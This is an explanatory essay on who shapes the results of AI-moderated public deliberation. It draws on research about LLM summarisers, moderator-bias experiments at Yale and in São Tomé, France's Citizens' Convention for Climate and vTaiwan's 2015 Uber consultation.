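# Who controls the AI that moderates public deliberation

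## What an AI moderator does and where control over it lies

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons about a shared question before anyone decides it. Juries and parliaments deliberate, and governments also organise citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary citizens chosen by lottery study a public question and make recommendations. Theorists who favour deliberation, such as Jürgen Habermas and James Fishkin, hold that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it and not only from a count of preferences. An AI moderator is any AI system that selects, orders, prompts, rewrites or summarises what participants in a deliberation say. Some, known as AI facilitators, take part live in a group's conversation, while others work in the background on text that thousands of people have typed separately.

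Organisers bring in software because deliberation is hard to run with large numbers of people. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) puts the typical citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people. Organisers have to find trained facilitators, a balanced sample, a venue and money to pay participants, and these costs grow with every table. If one moderator can look after ten people, a million people need 100,000 moderators. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the difficulty using Fishkin's trilemma between counting everyone's voice equally, including as many people as possible, and having those people think the matter through. A referendum gives up careful thought, an open online forum gives up equality because organised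 groups can dominate it, and a carefully run assembly gives up mass participation.

Teams of paid staff do read and sort very large consultations, though slowly and long after the participants have left. So Tessler and colleagues generalize too far when they add that no human mediator could combine twenty opinions, let alone a thousand.

### The path of one comment

Five parties can shape the result. The convener calls the deliberation, sets its question and receives its result. The vendor supplies the software. The model developer trained the language model that the software runs on. The operator configures and instructs the AI, and may be the convener, the vendor or the model developer. The participants supply the material and usually see the least of what happens to it.

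In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines a state government that runs an online deliberation on healthcare and receives 15,000 responses in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Suppose one comes from a woman who writes, in Spanish, that her undocumented neighbours avoid the clinic because they fear the staff will report them.

The first obstacle to her comment is the question, which the convener chooses before she writes anything. If the question is how the state should expand its clinics, a comment about fearing the clinics is already partly off topic. The convener also decides whom to invite, in which languages, and whether to use a lottery or an open link. Participants have some power too, since they can stay away or bring their friends, but people who have time and are organised use it more.

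Next, the comment has to be accepted into the discussion. Conveners often write seed statements so that early participants have something to vote on. After that, the operator's rules determine which contributions count as abusive, irrelevant or duplicate. A strict rule on duplicates could exclude the woman's comment because someone has already written that care should be easier to reach. If a language model applies the rule, how the developer trained it also affects the decision, especially when the comment is in a language the model handles less well.

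Once the comment is admitted, other participants have to see it. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, treats "who says what when" as the central problem of such software. The votes form a grid with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. A cell holds 1 if the person approves of the statement, 0 if not, and is blank if the person has never seen it. With 2,000 statements, a participant who votes on 40 fills only 2 per cent of a row, so the software has to choose which statement each person sees next, a step known as routing. Grossi describes the task as finding the statements that "best support" the deliberation, with the phrase in quotation marks because nobody has settled what "best" means. One rule might favour statements with few votes so far. Another might favour statements that already look popular, and under that rule the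 woman's comment could be left with a dozen votes. The vendor normally writes the rule, and the operator may adjust it.

The software then uses the incomplete grid to summarize participants' opinions. It may sort participants into opinion groups (sets of people who voted alike), as the open-source platform Polis does. It may rank the statements or choose a few to represent the whole set. All of these methods estimate how people would have responded to statements they never saw, and the vendor's choice of method determines which differences appear as a divide and which are averaged out.

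A language model writes the summary under a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which participants don't usually see. A line in that prompt about length, tone or the number of themes can determine whether a rare concern gets its own sentence. In Weinberg's story, the model produces a five-page report with four themes and groups the concerns raised in Spanish about undocumented residents under the general heading "access and affordability".

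Participants could still catch the error if, as Weinberg recommends, they see how the software represented their words and can correct it before the convener passes the result on. Without this participant check, even the organisers may not know that anything is missing. Tessler and colleagues concede that it is already hard to tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions rests partly on opinions that nobody expressed. They propose merging opinions in stages. A hundred tables of ten people would each agree on a statement, then each cluster of ten tables would agree on one, and finally all the clusters would do so together. People could then inspect the text at each level, though somebody would still have to decide who sits at which table.

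At the end of the process, the authority may or may not respond. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, divides public participation into input, processing and feedback, and locates much of the danger in the links between these stages. Even a perfect summary changes nothing if the minister ignores it. The convener thus controls the start and end of the process, while vendors, operators and model developers have most of their influence in the middle.

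### Order and wording

Agenda-setting means deciding which questions and options people consider, and in what order. For example, suppose three groups of equal size rank three options. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. In votes between two options, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two groups to one. No option beats both of the others, so if the winner of the first vote then faces the remaining option, a chair can determine the result by choosing which two options to put to a vote first.

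| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if people vote sincerely | Result if people think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

If everyone votes sincerely, the option the chair holds back until last always wins. The final column shows the result when everyone knows everyone else's ranking. In the top row, people who like A best can see that A would later lose to C, which they like least, so they vote for B at the start and B wins. This defeats the chair's original plan, but in this example a chair who expects voters to look ahead can pick another row.

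*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article from 1987, summarises earlier theory, in which the agenda-setter has near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones. It shows that the influence grows again, even with strategic voters, once the chair may use the full range of agendas that parliamentary practice allows. Practical evidence comes from Plott and Levine (1978), who came to the subject as members of a large flying club that was about to vote on which aircraft to keep. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, they concluded that control of the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, though they could not yet say how wide a range.

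The table does not apply directly to platforms that collect approvals of separate statements, because they hold no knockout votes. It applies more closely to an AI facilitator that takes a group through its options one at a time. On the large platforms, the equivalent power comes from choosing the question, the seed statements and the routing.

Framing is the choice of wording and context for presenting a question or a view. In Weinberg's healthcare story, for example, participants split over whether to prioritize rural clinics or urban hospitals, but the summary presents them as broadly agreed on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Every participant might endorse that phrase, but a legislator who read it would not learn that there was a choice to make.

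Participants may not notice steering, which is a shift in the result that comes from the moderator and not from their own exchange. In Plott and Merlob's experiments, reported in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, a designer used subcommittees, chairs and voting rules to move group decisions towards the designer's own preference, and the participants thought the procedure fair. Parisi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, likewise found more trust in the conditions where the AI facilitator pushed the outcome most. Good exit-survey scores are therefore weak evidence that nobody steered the group.

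### Capture, model bias and design choices

The woman's comment could have been left out of the report for several reasons. The governor's office may have wanted a report without immigration in it and told the operator so. The language model may represent unusual views poorly, whatever its instructions. Or someone may have capped the report at four themes because legislators do not read long documents. The five-page report is consistent with all three explanations. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to read the system prompt, run the comments through a different model, and then run them again with room for eight themes.

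The governor's intervention would be capture, meaning that a party controls a process for its own ends while the process still appears to serve the participants. A convener is well placed to do this. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a study of AI in American administrative law, considers a system in which government agencies control the AI interfaces that explain the agencies' own proposals to the public. It also warns that vendors who build and maintain the systems for public participation could gain leverage over the agencies that depend on those systems. Weinberg thinks public bodies are badly equipped to resist, because they lack technical staff and routinely waive or neglect their audit rights.

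A model can be biased without anyone intending it. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested 18 language models as summarisers. For part of the study, they collected 1,000 opinions on US tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each writer whether their view differed from that of most Americans. They scored how well each summary captured each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who said they held a minority view, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

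The gap of 0.08 is slightly larger than the 0.07 that separated the best model from the worst in overall quality, so switching to a better model would not obviously close it. Group size did not explain the gap, which shrank to 0.002 or less when the researchers picked groups of opinions at random in a similar ratio. The order in which the models received the opinions made no meaningful difference. The main weakness of these results is that the scores came from a smaller model, trained on human ratings, whose agreement with human judges was only moderate (a correlation of about 0.48).

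Ordinary design choices are the hardest of the three to judge, because there may be no undistorted result to compare them with. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out that every method of representing a public assumes something about what counts as representative. Pollsters assume that a small random sample can stand for everyone. Platforms that look for common ground treat a statement as representative if people who otherwise disagree both endorse it. Neither assumption is a mistake, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same population. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will does not exist independently of some procedure for finding it.

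Some of these choices also come with the product. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a government that buys a leading AI model takes on value judgements its developer built in, and that these judgements can cause harm even when the model works as intended.

### The dispute over using AI at all

Advocates of AI moderation such as Enríquez and colleagues want to extend the benefits of deliberation to more than a few hundred people at a time. They cite studies in which participants learned facts, moderated their positions and came to dislike their opponents less. They divide the process into four stages: drawing out people's views, helping them reflect, structuring their exchange, and synthesising what they said. In their view, AI can assist at each stage so long as it never reaches conclusions on the participants' behalf. They also doubt that doing without AI is a real alternative,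 since public argument already takes place on social media, where algorithms reward posts that attract attention.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that facilitation by a large language model can improve a group's performance, and suggests using it when trained people are unavailable or too expensive. The study took place in a laboratory and did not compare the model with human facilitators. Enríquez and colleagues accept that the parts have worked in carefully designed settings but have not yet proved reliable across real deployments.

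The most searching criticism applies even if the technology works. Farrell and Han (2025), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object to the project's view of politics, in which citizens set their interests aside and reason their way to agreement. They call it implausible that anyone can "scrub power relations from democracy". In their view, people enter politics as members of parties, unions, churches and movements, and accept defeats because they expect to bargain again. One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes suburban churches, Islamic centres and rural organisers. Its members disagreed bitterly when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Farrell and Han credit the coalition's survival to years of regular meetings in which its leaders had practised negotiating with one another. An AI summary could have described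 the disagreement accurately without helping to hold the coalition together.

Both sides of the argument cite the American dispute over how to allocate kidneys for transplant. Doctors, patients and donor families fought over the formula for many years and ended with one that most of them could accept. Tessler and colleagues think the only serious flaw in the process was that it took twenty years, and they want AI to deliver something similar quickly. Farrell and Han, who put the time at a decade, think the long quarrel turned rival interests into a public able to act together. The case doesn't show who is right, because nobody tried a faster process. But patients had to wait under the old rules in the meantime, and that serious harm has to be weighed against whatever the long argument achieved.

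The two camps are closer than this suggests. Farrell and Han call one DeepMind mediation system genuinely new and think such a tool might help an organised group find its own common purpose. Tessler and colleagues worry about "cooking the books", meaning silencing minorities or displacing human judgement in the name of better discussion, and leave open who should train and deploy the system. But more transparency, the usual remedy, does not fully answer the objection about power. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) warns that features for tracing and challenging a summary can end up being just for show if institutions ignore the challenges, and that people with spare time and digital skill may dominate this process too.

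Revel and Pénigaud take a middle position. They would use AI syntheses as a compass, to show a public where it might agree and where it cannot, but never make them binding. That keeps the software from making the decision. It does less to stop a convener from writing the question, commissioning the summary and then quoting it to support a decision the convener had already made, a misuse that Revel and Pénigaud also warn against.

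## Human moderators and organisers: a Yale experiment and the French climate convention

A human moderator can steer a group towards one side by choosing who speaks, summarising selectively, or simply giving an opinion. It is hard to tell from watching how much difference this makes, because a group that ends up agreeing with its moderator may have agreed all along.

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning the view each moderator would express. 107 students on an introductory politics course at Yale University voted on their own coursework in autumn 2007. The votes bound the whole class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. They first chose between three short papers (option A) and one short paper and one eight-page paper (option B). Then they chose between a single final exam on the whole course (A) and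 a midterm followed by a final on the later lectures (B).

The researchers divided the class into 24 groups of four to six. Each group discussed each question for 15 minutes, with a graduate student as moderator, then voted by secret ballot. Some moderators read a neutral script. Others made three short statements in favour of one option, at the start, halfway through and at the end, and could nod or shake their heads while students spoke. They could do nothing else, and complained afterwards that the script left them feeling paralysed.

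The students had also stated their preferences before the discussions:

| Vote | Moderator's script | Preferred B before | Voted for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Neutral | 8 of 41 | 7 of 41 |
| Writing | For A | 4 of 34 | 1 of 34 |
| Writing | For B | 4 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Exam | Neutral | 38 of 49 | 46 of 49 |
| Exam | For A | 24 of 27 | 20 of 27 |
| Exam | For B | 23 of 31 | 30 of 31 |

On the writing requirement, 83 per cent of the students with a neutral moderator voted for A and 17 per cent for B. When the moderator argued for A, the vote for A rose to 97 per cent, and when the moderator argued for B, the vote for B rose to 37.5 per cent. On the exam, 94 per cent of the students with a neutral moderator voted for B, but only 74 per cent did when the moderator argued for A. A moderator who argued for B made no clear difference to the exam vote, since hardly anyone was left to persuade.

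These effects are not all equally well supported. Preferences recorded beforehand show that the groups whose moderator argued for three short papers already leaned that way more strongly than the neutral groups. When Spada and Vreeland adjust for this, the 14-point effect shrinks to 7 points, which could easily be chance. The shift towards the long paper remains after the same adjustment, at 23 points.

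The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 20.5-point effect runs from just above zero to 41 points, and it is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every student as a separate case. The students voted after arguing in groups of four or five for a quarter of an hour, so their votes were not independent, and the researchers handed out scripts by group. Spada and Vreeland think no correction is necessary because they formed the groups at random, but random assignment does not remove the influence that members had on each other afterwards. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a moderator's stated opinion can change votes, but much weaker evidence of the size of the effect.

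The Yale experiment also cannot separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from the effect of the moderator's arguments. One script reminded students that they could use the short paper as a draft for the long one. A student who changed her mind because of this reminder may have been reasoning well, while one who followed the moderator's nods was probably deferring. Both would count as steering, but most people would object only to the second. Even a good reminder is unfair, however, if only some groups hear it.

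A turn-taking rule that expressed no opinion had almost as large an effect on the first vote. In some randomly chosen groups, everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice. On the writing requirement, this raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator's script. The rule had no similar effect on the exam vote, so the result may be due to chance. If it is real, whoever programs the turn-taking in an AI facilitator has about as much influence as someone who gives it an opinion, and participants are far less likely to suspect it.

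### Would moderators matter as much elsewhere?

Undergraduates may be unusually persuadable, or may defer to graduate students. But these students understood the question well, their moderators had no power over their grades, and the script limited what the moderators could do. In 2009, Spada observed moderators in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city where residents help decide how to spend public money. They interrupted, shouted, and warned that people who criticised the city government would get no funding for their projects. Spada and Vreeland therefore suspect that their experiment understates what biased moderators do in practice.

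That is plausible for places like Porto Alegre, but it doesn't follow that moderators always steer. In a nationwide experiment in Tanzania, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a representative sample of voters to discuss what the country should do with its newly discovered natural gas. Deliberation changed opinions on several points, including borrowing limits and fuel subsidies, and the researchers found no evidence that the facilitators had influenced the results. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, is known for deliberative polls in which professional moderators are told to stay neutral, whereas the Yale moderators who moved votes were told to take sides. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that moderators' instructions matter a good deal.

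Evidence of a larger effect comes from São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the west coast of Africa. After a military coup, the government held a national forum in 2004 on how the country should spend its money. The organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to 148 groups of about 15 to 20 people, which allowed Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) to test the leaders' influence in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*. Spada and Vreeland report that differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in what the groups concluded.

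Humphreys and colleagues also found that groups tended to reach conclusions resembling their leaders' preferences. This finding is less secure, because they asked the leaders for those preferences about a week after the meetings. A leader whom the group had persuaded, or who wanted to look effective, might have reported the group's view as their own. Imai and Yamamoto (2010), in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, showed that such errors can considerably exaggerate the leaders' apparent effect, and that without further assumptions the data cannot rule out an effect of zero. Their criticism does not affect the simpler finding that it mattered who led the group, whether or not the group moved towards the leader's preferences.

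### Many moderators or one

Humphreys and colleagues could detect the leaders' influence only because the leaders differed. If one person had led all 148 groups, they would have used the same calculation and attributed none of the variation to leadership, however strongly that person leaned to one side. An organiser who puts the same AI facilitator at every table creates this situation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters whether moderators' biases are independent. Suppose a deliberation has 100 tables of equal size, and each moderator shifts the vote at their table in one direction or the other. The shifts average zero over many moderators and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so roughly two in three moderators shift their table by less than 10 points. If the biases are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the overall shift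 is 10 divided by the square root of 100, or 1 point. If a single system moderates every table with the same bias, nothing cancels, and the standard deviation stays at 10 points.

Suppose that, left to themselves, the participants would have supported a proposal by 55 to 45. If biases follow a bell curve, a shared bias would reverse the result about three times in ten. A hundred moderators with independent biases would reverse it less than one time in a million.

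Actual deliberations fall between these extremes because human moderators are not fully independent. They may come from the same organisations or have taken the same training course. If *r* is the correlation between any two moderators' biases, the standard deviation for *n* moderators is 10 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). With 100 moderators and a correlation of 0.25, it is 5.1 points, about half the figure for the single system. Recruiting another thousand moderators would hardly help, because at that correlation the standard deviation cannot fall below 5.

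Spada and Vreeland suggest a bias that human moderators might share. Discussion groups in laboratories, which have no moderator, tend to push people towards extremes, while deliberative polls, which have professional moderators, do not. Many of these professionals have trained in conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant time, so they may be unintentionally nudging every group towards agreement. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if correct, it would cast doubt on some organisers' claim that deliberation itself calms people down.

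A single AI system might not behave identically at every table either, since what it says depends on what people say to it. It is easier to audit and correct than a hundred human moderators, because an auditor has only one system to test and a correction reaches every table at once. But somebody has to know that a correction is needed, and comparing the tables won't reveal that.

### Who set the terms in France

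Moderators work within limits set by others. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met between October 2019 and June 2020, shows how many decisions go into setting those limits, and it is unusually well documented. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) is by members of a group of 30 social scientists who sat in on the sessions, recorded conversations and surveyed the convention's members.

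The convention grew out of the Yellow Vests, a protest movement that began in November 2018, partly against a planned rise in the carbon tax. In April 2019 President Emmanuel Macron announced that citizens chosen by lottery would draw up climate measures, and promised to submit them "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the government for direct action. In a letter that July, the Prime Minister set the goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The 150 citizens could choose which measures to propose for meeting it.

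The letter assigned the organising of the convention to the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a consultative assembly. The Prime Minister also nominated two co-chairs for a governance committee: Thierry Pech, who ran the think tank Terra Nova, and Laurence Tubiana, who headed the European Climate Foundation. The co-chairs appointed 13 members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. CESE's list of them included two of its own members, the climatologist Jean Jouzel and Anne-Marie Ducroux, who chaired its environment section. Two more seats went to members of the convention, who changed at each session.

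This committee had most of the powers that an AI system's operator would have, and several of the convener's. It set the agenda and the procedures. It divided the subject into five themes (housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work) and randomly assigned citizens to a group for each. It appointed 19 technical advisers and six lawyers, and invited about 130 other experts to speak, some of them at the citizens' request. The organisers hired a consortium of professional facilitators, who led the discussions. Three guarantors monitored the impartiality of the process and wrote a report after each session.

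The lottery also involved choices. Organisers generated 300,000 telephone numbers at random, reached 11,400 people and selected 190 to match the population by age, gender, education, occupation, region and type of settlement. Unlike the organisers of the British climate assembly, they did not select by attitude to climate change. People could decline, and those who took part were more concerned about the environment than the French public.

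### From an idea to a draft law

Because Macron had asked for proposals that could become law directly, the citizens needed help with drafting. Between sessions, the facilitators compiled their ideas, the technical advisers assessed them and the lawyers put them into legal language. The citizens then started the next session from the reworked text. Advisers sometimes changed the meaning of the proposals while working on them between sessions, in ways that a facilitator in front of a group could not.

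Near the end of the process, the housing group received a 34-page text that the technical advisers had written from its recommendations. Members complained that it was full of bans, fines and penalties. They had accepted some compulsion, but only after incentives had been tried, and they were more comfortable imposing it on institutions than on individuals. They raised this with the advisers, who corrected the text that weekend. This participant check worked because the members remembered what they had said and could talk to the people who had rewritten it.

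The lawyers' versions were more contentious. Committee members from CESE thought that the lawyers should remain the authors and that citizens should not vote on legal wording. Other members wanted the citizens to be able to adopt the texts as their own. They compromised by letting citizens reject a legal text at an online meeting if at least 15 people voted against it. Sixty-eight took part, and they rejected five of the 95 texts. The other 90 may have passed because the lawyers had been faithful to the citizens' proposals, or because 15 votes is a lot to require when only 68 people take part and lay readers can easily miss a shift of meaning in a legal clause.

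At the final session in June 2020, the citizens voted on 150 measures, which the organisers had grouped into 44 blocks of up to 13. A member who disliked one measure therefore had to accept it or vote against the whole block. The citizens approved every block except a proposal to cut the working week from 35 hours to 28. A lower speed limit on motorways passed with 60 per cent, and every other successful block got at least 85 per cent. The citizens had little idea whether the package would meet the target, because the technical advisers had given them only rough ratings of each measure's impact, a few days earlier, and no estimate of the combined effect.

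### What became of "without filter"

A week later Macron accepted 146 of the 149 approved measures. He rejected the motorway speed limit, a 4 per cent tax on company dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

The government then reworked the proposals into a bill, and companies that had paid little attention to the convention began to lobby. Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that investigates large companies, reported that trade associations and their allies mounted an all-out campaign to get rid of the measures while officials were drafting the bill. In an assessment published with the bill in February 2021, the government estimated that the bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target. The High Council on Climate, an advisory body, suggested that even this was too optimistic. Parliament agreed on a law in July 2021, after members of the National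 Assembly proposed more than 7,000 amendments. The Senate blocked a planned referendum on adding climate protection to the first article of the constitution.

The citizens met again in February 2021 to grade the government out of ten. They gave an average of 3.3 to its response to their proposals and 2.5 to how far that response would allow France to reach the target fairly. A group of about 20 gave zeros regardless of what had happened to each measure, which lowered the averages, but the median grades were only 3 and 2. The citizens gave 7.6 to the idea that citizens' assemblies can improve democracy.

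Macron could not have kept the promise as he made it, because a president cannot oblige parliament to pass a bill unchanged. By February 2021 the government had put roughly a tenth of the proposals into effect directly. The rest went through the filters that the promise had seemed to rule out. CESE's published account of the process had described a more modest commitment, to respond publicly and publish a provisional timetable, and the government would have been easier to hold to that.

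### How far the organisers steered

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the steering bodies, especially the governance committee, significantly influenced how the discussions were framed, but that the citizens kept their freedom of choice. The best evidence is the carbon tax. Experts recommended it repeatedly, Macron favoured it, and a small majority of members privately supported it at the beginning. Some people suspected that the president had called the convention to get it approved. Yet the citizens angrily rejected it in a plenary session, and none of their 149 measures was a national carbon tax. A convention controlled by the government would probably not have rejected the tax or proposed three measures that the president then vetoed.

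The episode shows that the citizens could refuse an option that organisers and experts presented to them, but it is less informative about options that nobody presented. Attac France, an activist organisation, objects in *Quelques critiques de la convention citoyenne sur le climat* that the information given to the citizens was poorly defined and that the governance committee managed matters from day to day. It prefers a model in which about ten people, including experts with sharply opposed opinions, agree on the whole programme of evidence before the citizens arrive. Such a committee would have found it harder to slant the evidence, but settling the programme in advance would also have left the citizens less room to ask for speakers of their own.

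*Deliberating on Climate Action*, an earlier paper by the researchers who observed the convention, makes another criticism, that a strong emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. The organisers see this differently. Clara Pisani-Ferry, an adviser to one of the co-chairs, wrote Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention* (2020) with another organiser. It describes the purpose of a convention as showing that citizens with rich and varied information can overcome some of their divisions and produce precise proposals. On this view, the organisers were supposed to help people reach agreement.

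That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the votes harder to interpret. Approval of 85 or 95 per cent might reflect months of careful persuasion, or a procedure that bundled measures together and gave objectors few chances to be heard. At Yale, the groups with neutral moderators provided a comparison, but nobody ran a second French convention with different organisers. Thirty observers saw a great deal, including the citizens' defiance, but had no way to tell what the same 150 people would have decided under another committee.

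### Safeguards that an AI moderator could lack

The most familiar safeguard of a citizens' assembly is choosing participants by lottery, which makes it hard for an organised group to fill the room. Organisers can still use a lottery when software moderates, but it protects only the choice of participants. Spada and Vreeland recommend choosing moderators at random too, as in São Tomé, so that interest groups cannot target them and their biases may cancel out. Random selection is not possible when a single AI system moderates every table. An organiser could assign different language models to different tables, which would show whether the choice of model changed the result but would not reveal a bias that all the models shared.

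Oversight is harder to carry over to AI facilitators. The French guarantors could sit in a room and hear what a facilitator said. Guarantors could also hear what an AI facilitator said, but that would not tell them what the operator had told it to do. They would need to read the system prompt, be told of every change to it or the underlying model, and have someone on hand who could test both. Attac France's proposal could be adapted quite easily. The people with opposed opinions who agree on the evidence could agree on the prompt at the same time.

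Organisers of an assembly try to balance the evidence by inviting speakers from different sides, and participants can take into account who is speaking. When the head of the Paris airports lectured the French convention on the history of the climate, a member interrupted to ask what it would take to reduce short flights. The members knew whose interests the speaker represented and were openly sceptical of his claims about the airports' environmental record. When a language model offers a fact or suggests an argument, it draws on training data that no committee selected for balance, and participants have no comparable way to judge where its emphasis comes from.

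An AI moderator could be easier to scrutinise than human organisers, provided its operator keeps records and agrees to publish them. The French organisers streamed some plenary sessions but kept group discussions and drafting confidential from the sixth session onwards, to shield the citizens from outside pressure. An AI system can keep a complete log of what it received and wrote. An investigator could use that log to rerun the same comments under neutral instructions, which is impossible with a human facilitator.

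Spada and Vreeland also suggest warning participants that a moderator may influence them, since people resist persuasion better when they expect it. Where the stakes are high, they suggest using several moderators with different views. Either measure could work with AI, but a general notice that software is present would probably do little if it didn't say what the software had been instructed to achieve.

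Human moderation is also protected, in a way no rulebook lists, by the need to pass biased instructions through people who might refuse to follow them or tell others. This protection isn't strong, since all twelve moderators in the Yale experiment followed their scripts and the students didn't find out while it was running. But a government that wanted to slant the discussion at a hundred tables would need a hundred moderators to keep quiet, whereas with a single AI system it would need silence only from the few people who can see the prompt.

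## vTaiwan: the Uber consultation and what the government did with it

vTaiwan is a Taiwanese consultation process in which volunteers and civil servants gather opinions online, look for points of agreement and put them to the ministries concerned. Its best-known case is a 2015 consultation on Uber, the ride-hailing company, for which the organisers used Polis, the platform that sorts voters into opinion groups. They had no language model to instruct. But a few people still chose the question, edited what participants wrote and decided what the votes meant, and legislators later settled Uber's fate by a separate route.

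vTaiwan grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters angry about the government's secretive trade dealings with China occupied parliament for three weeks. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped with live streaming and facilitation during the occupation, recalls that about 20 civil society organisations had agreed on a common set of demands by the end of it. At the end of that year, the government made open data and public participation national policy and hired Tang to advise the cabinet.

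The government also turned to g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a network of civic hackers. Its members started in 2012 by building shadow versions of government websites, which visitors reached by changing "gov" in the address to "g0v", according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio, presented a prototype at a g0v hackathon, and volunteers turned it into vTaiwan. *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng's academic critique of the Uber case, dates this to 2015. *vTaiwan*, a case study by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, gives 2014 and calls the Uber consultation the first test of the process. The transcript of the August 2015 Uber meeting on archive.tw (2015) records a civil servant mentioning attending for the sixth time, so the consultation can't have been the first test.

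Before the Uber consultation, Tang explains, vTaiwan's legitimacy had rested on getting every domestic stakeholder to turn up and agree on a working group, so that neither the press nor parliament could deny there was a consensus. That did not work for Uber, so the organisers opened the first stage to anyone who wanted to vote.

### The question and the first ten statements

vTaiwan accepted only certain subjects. Its slides on Speaker Deck list four conditions: the main stakeholders had to be internet users, the subject had to bear directly on laws or regulations, the question had to be open-ended with no solution fixed beforehand, and the first discussion had to last at least 30 days. Someone at the Uber meeting joked that cannabis would therefore never be a vTaiwan topic. The Computational Democracy Project regards the restriction as good strategy, since it let vTaiwan take up digital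 issues on which ordinary lawmaking had stalled. But it also kept the process away from most public business. Even on Uber it suited some stakeholders better than others. A speaker with 20 years' experience of the taxi trade told the meeting that only about a third of drivers had taken up the new technology, while most still queued at ranks or cruised for passengers.

The organisers asked whether UberX, the company's service using private cars, needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car-hire firms. In the introduction to the poll, vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, they called online ride-hailing an innovative service and said that UberX offered different choices and experiences, but did not mention that the transport ministry already considered it illegal. Moats and Tseng object that a yes-or-no question makes two opposing camps likely from the outset, and suggest asking how the government should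 regulate Uber, if at all. The organisers may have wanted an answer that officials could use directly, but their question does not fit well with their own rule about keeping questions open-ended.

On 30 June, about two weeks before official voting began, a moderator entered ten seed statements. Three let people say who they were ("I am a Taxi driver", for example). The other seven covered issues including peak-time pricing, a crackdown on unlicensed taxis, clear markings on Uber cars, insurance for drivers and paying tax locally.

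Tang later summed up the consensus as three demands on Uber: pay tax, display registration prominently and provide proof of insurance. All three resemble statements among the moderator's first ten, so the public endorsed much of the final list but did not originate it. This doesn't show that the moderator planted the result, since anyone preparing a discussion of Uber in 2015 would have thought of tax and insurance, and participants could have voted the statements down.

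The moderator also edited what participants wrote. Contributors had to begin with "I feel", make one point at a time, avoid questions and not reply to one another. When someone argued that Uber was an IT platform, the moderator added the opposite view, that it was a service business employing drivers. On the second day the moderator deleted four statements in a row. Three were long complaints, two saying that the government had ordered Uber to stop and then let it carry on, and one saying that Uber should lose its licence for running a taxi service while registered as an IT company. The fourth was short, "No insurance no protection", and the moderator may have deleted it because it did not start with "I feel".

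Moats and Tseng think the moderator probably wrote a shorter statement to replace the complaints. The replacement called on the government to try to suspend Uber's business and added that citizens did not have to express their opinions on the matter. It ended with more negative votes than any other statement in the poll. But it broke the rule of one point per statement, so a person might have voted against it because they wanted Uber to stay, or because they disliked being told that their opinion was unnecessary. The original complaints made no such claim about citizens' opinions, so if the moderator did write the replacement, the editing deprived the anti-Uber side of a fair test of its position.

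### How four groups became two

According to an unsigned analysis on the project's website, *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*, the poll ran from 17 July to 15 August 2015, though Moats and Tseng say official voting started on 15 July. Working from the voting data, they count 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. On average, each person voted on 27 statements, or 14 per cent of the list. Shareable gives 3,000 participants.

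Anyone could join, and the organisers advertised on Facebook, according to an article by Paula Berman excerpted in translation in Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* Nobody selected participants to resemble the population. On the first day, "I am a Taxi driver" and "I am a Uber driver" were among the statements with the least support, which suggests that few of the early voters drove for a living. vTaiwan warned that the system was for finding shared opinions, not for counting supporters, but almost everyone who later used the results quoted percentages.

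The software divided participants into four groups on the first day, three on the second and two on the third. There were still two at the end. One wanted the authorities to act against Uber, and the other liked the service.

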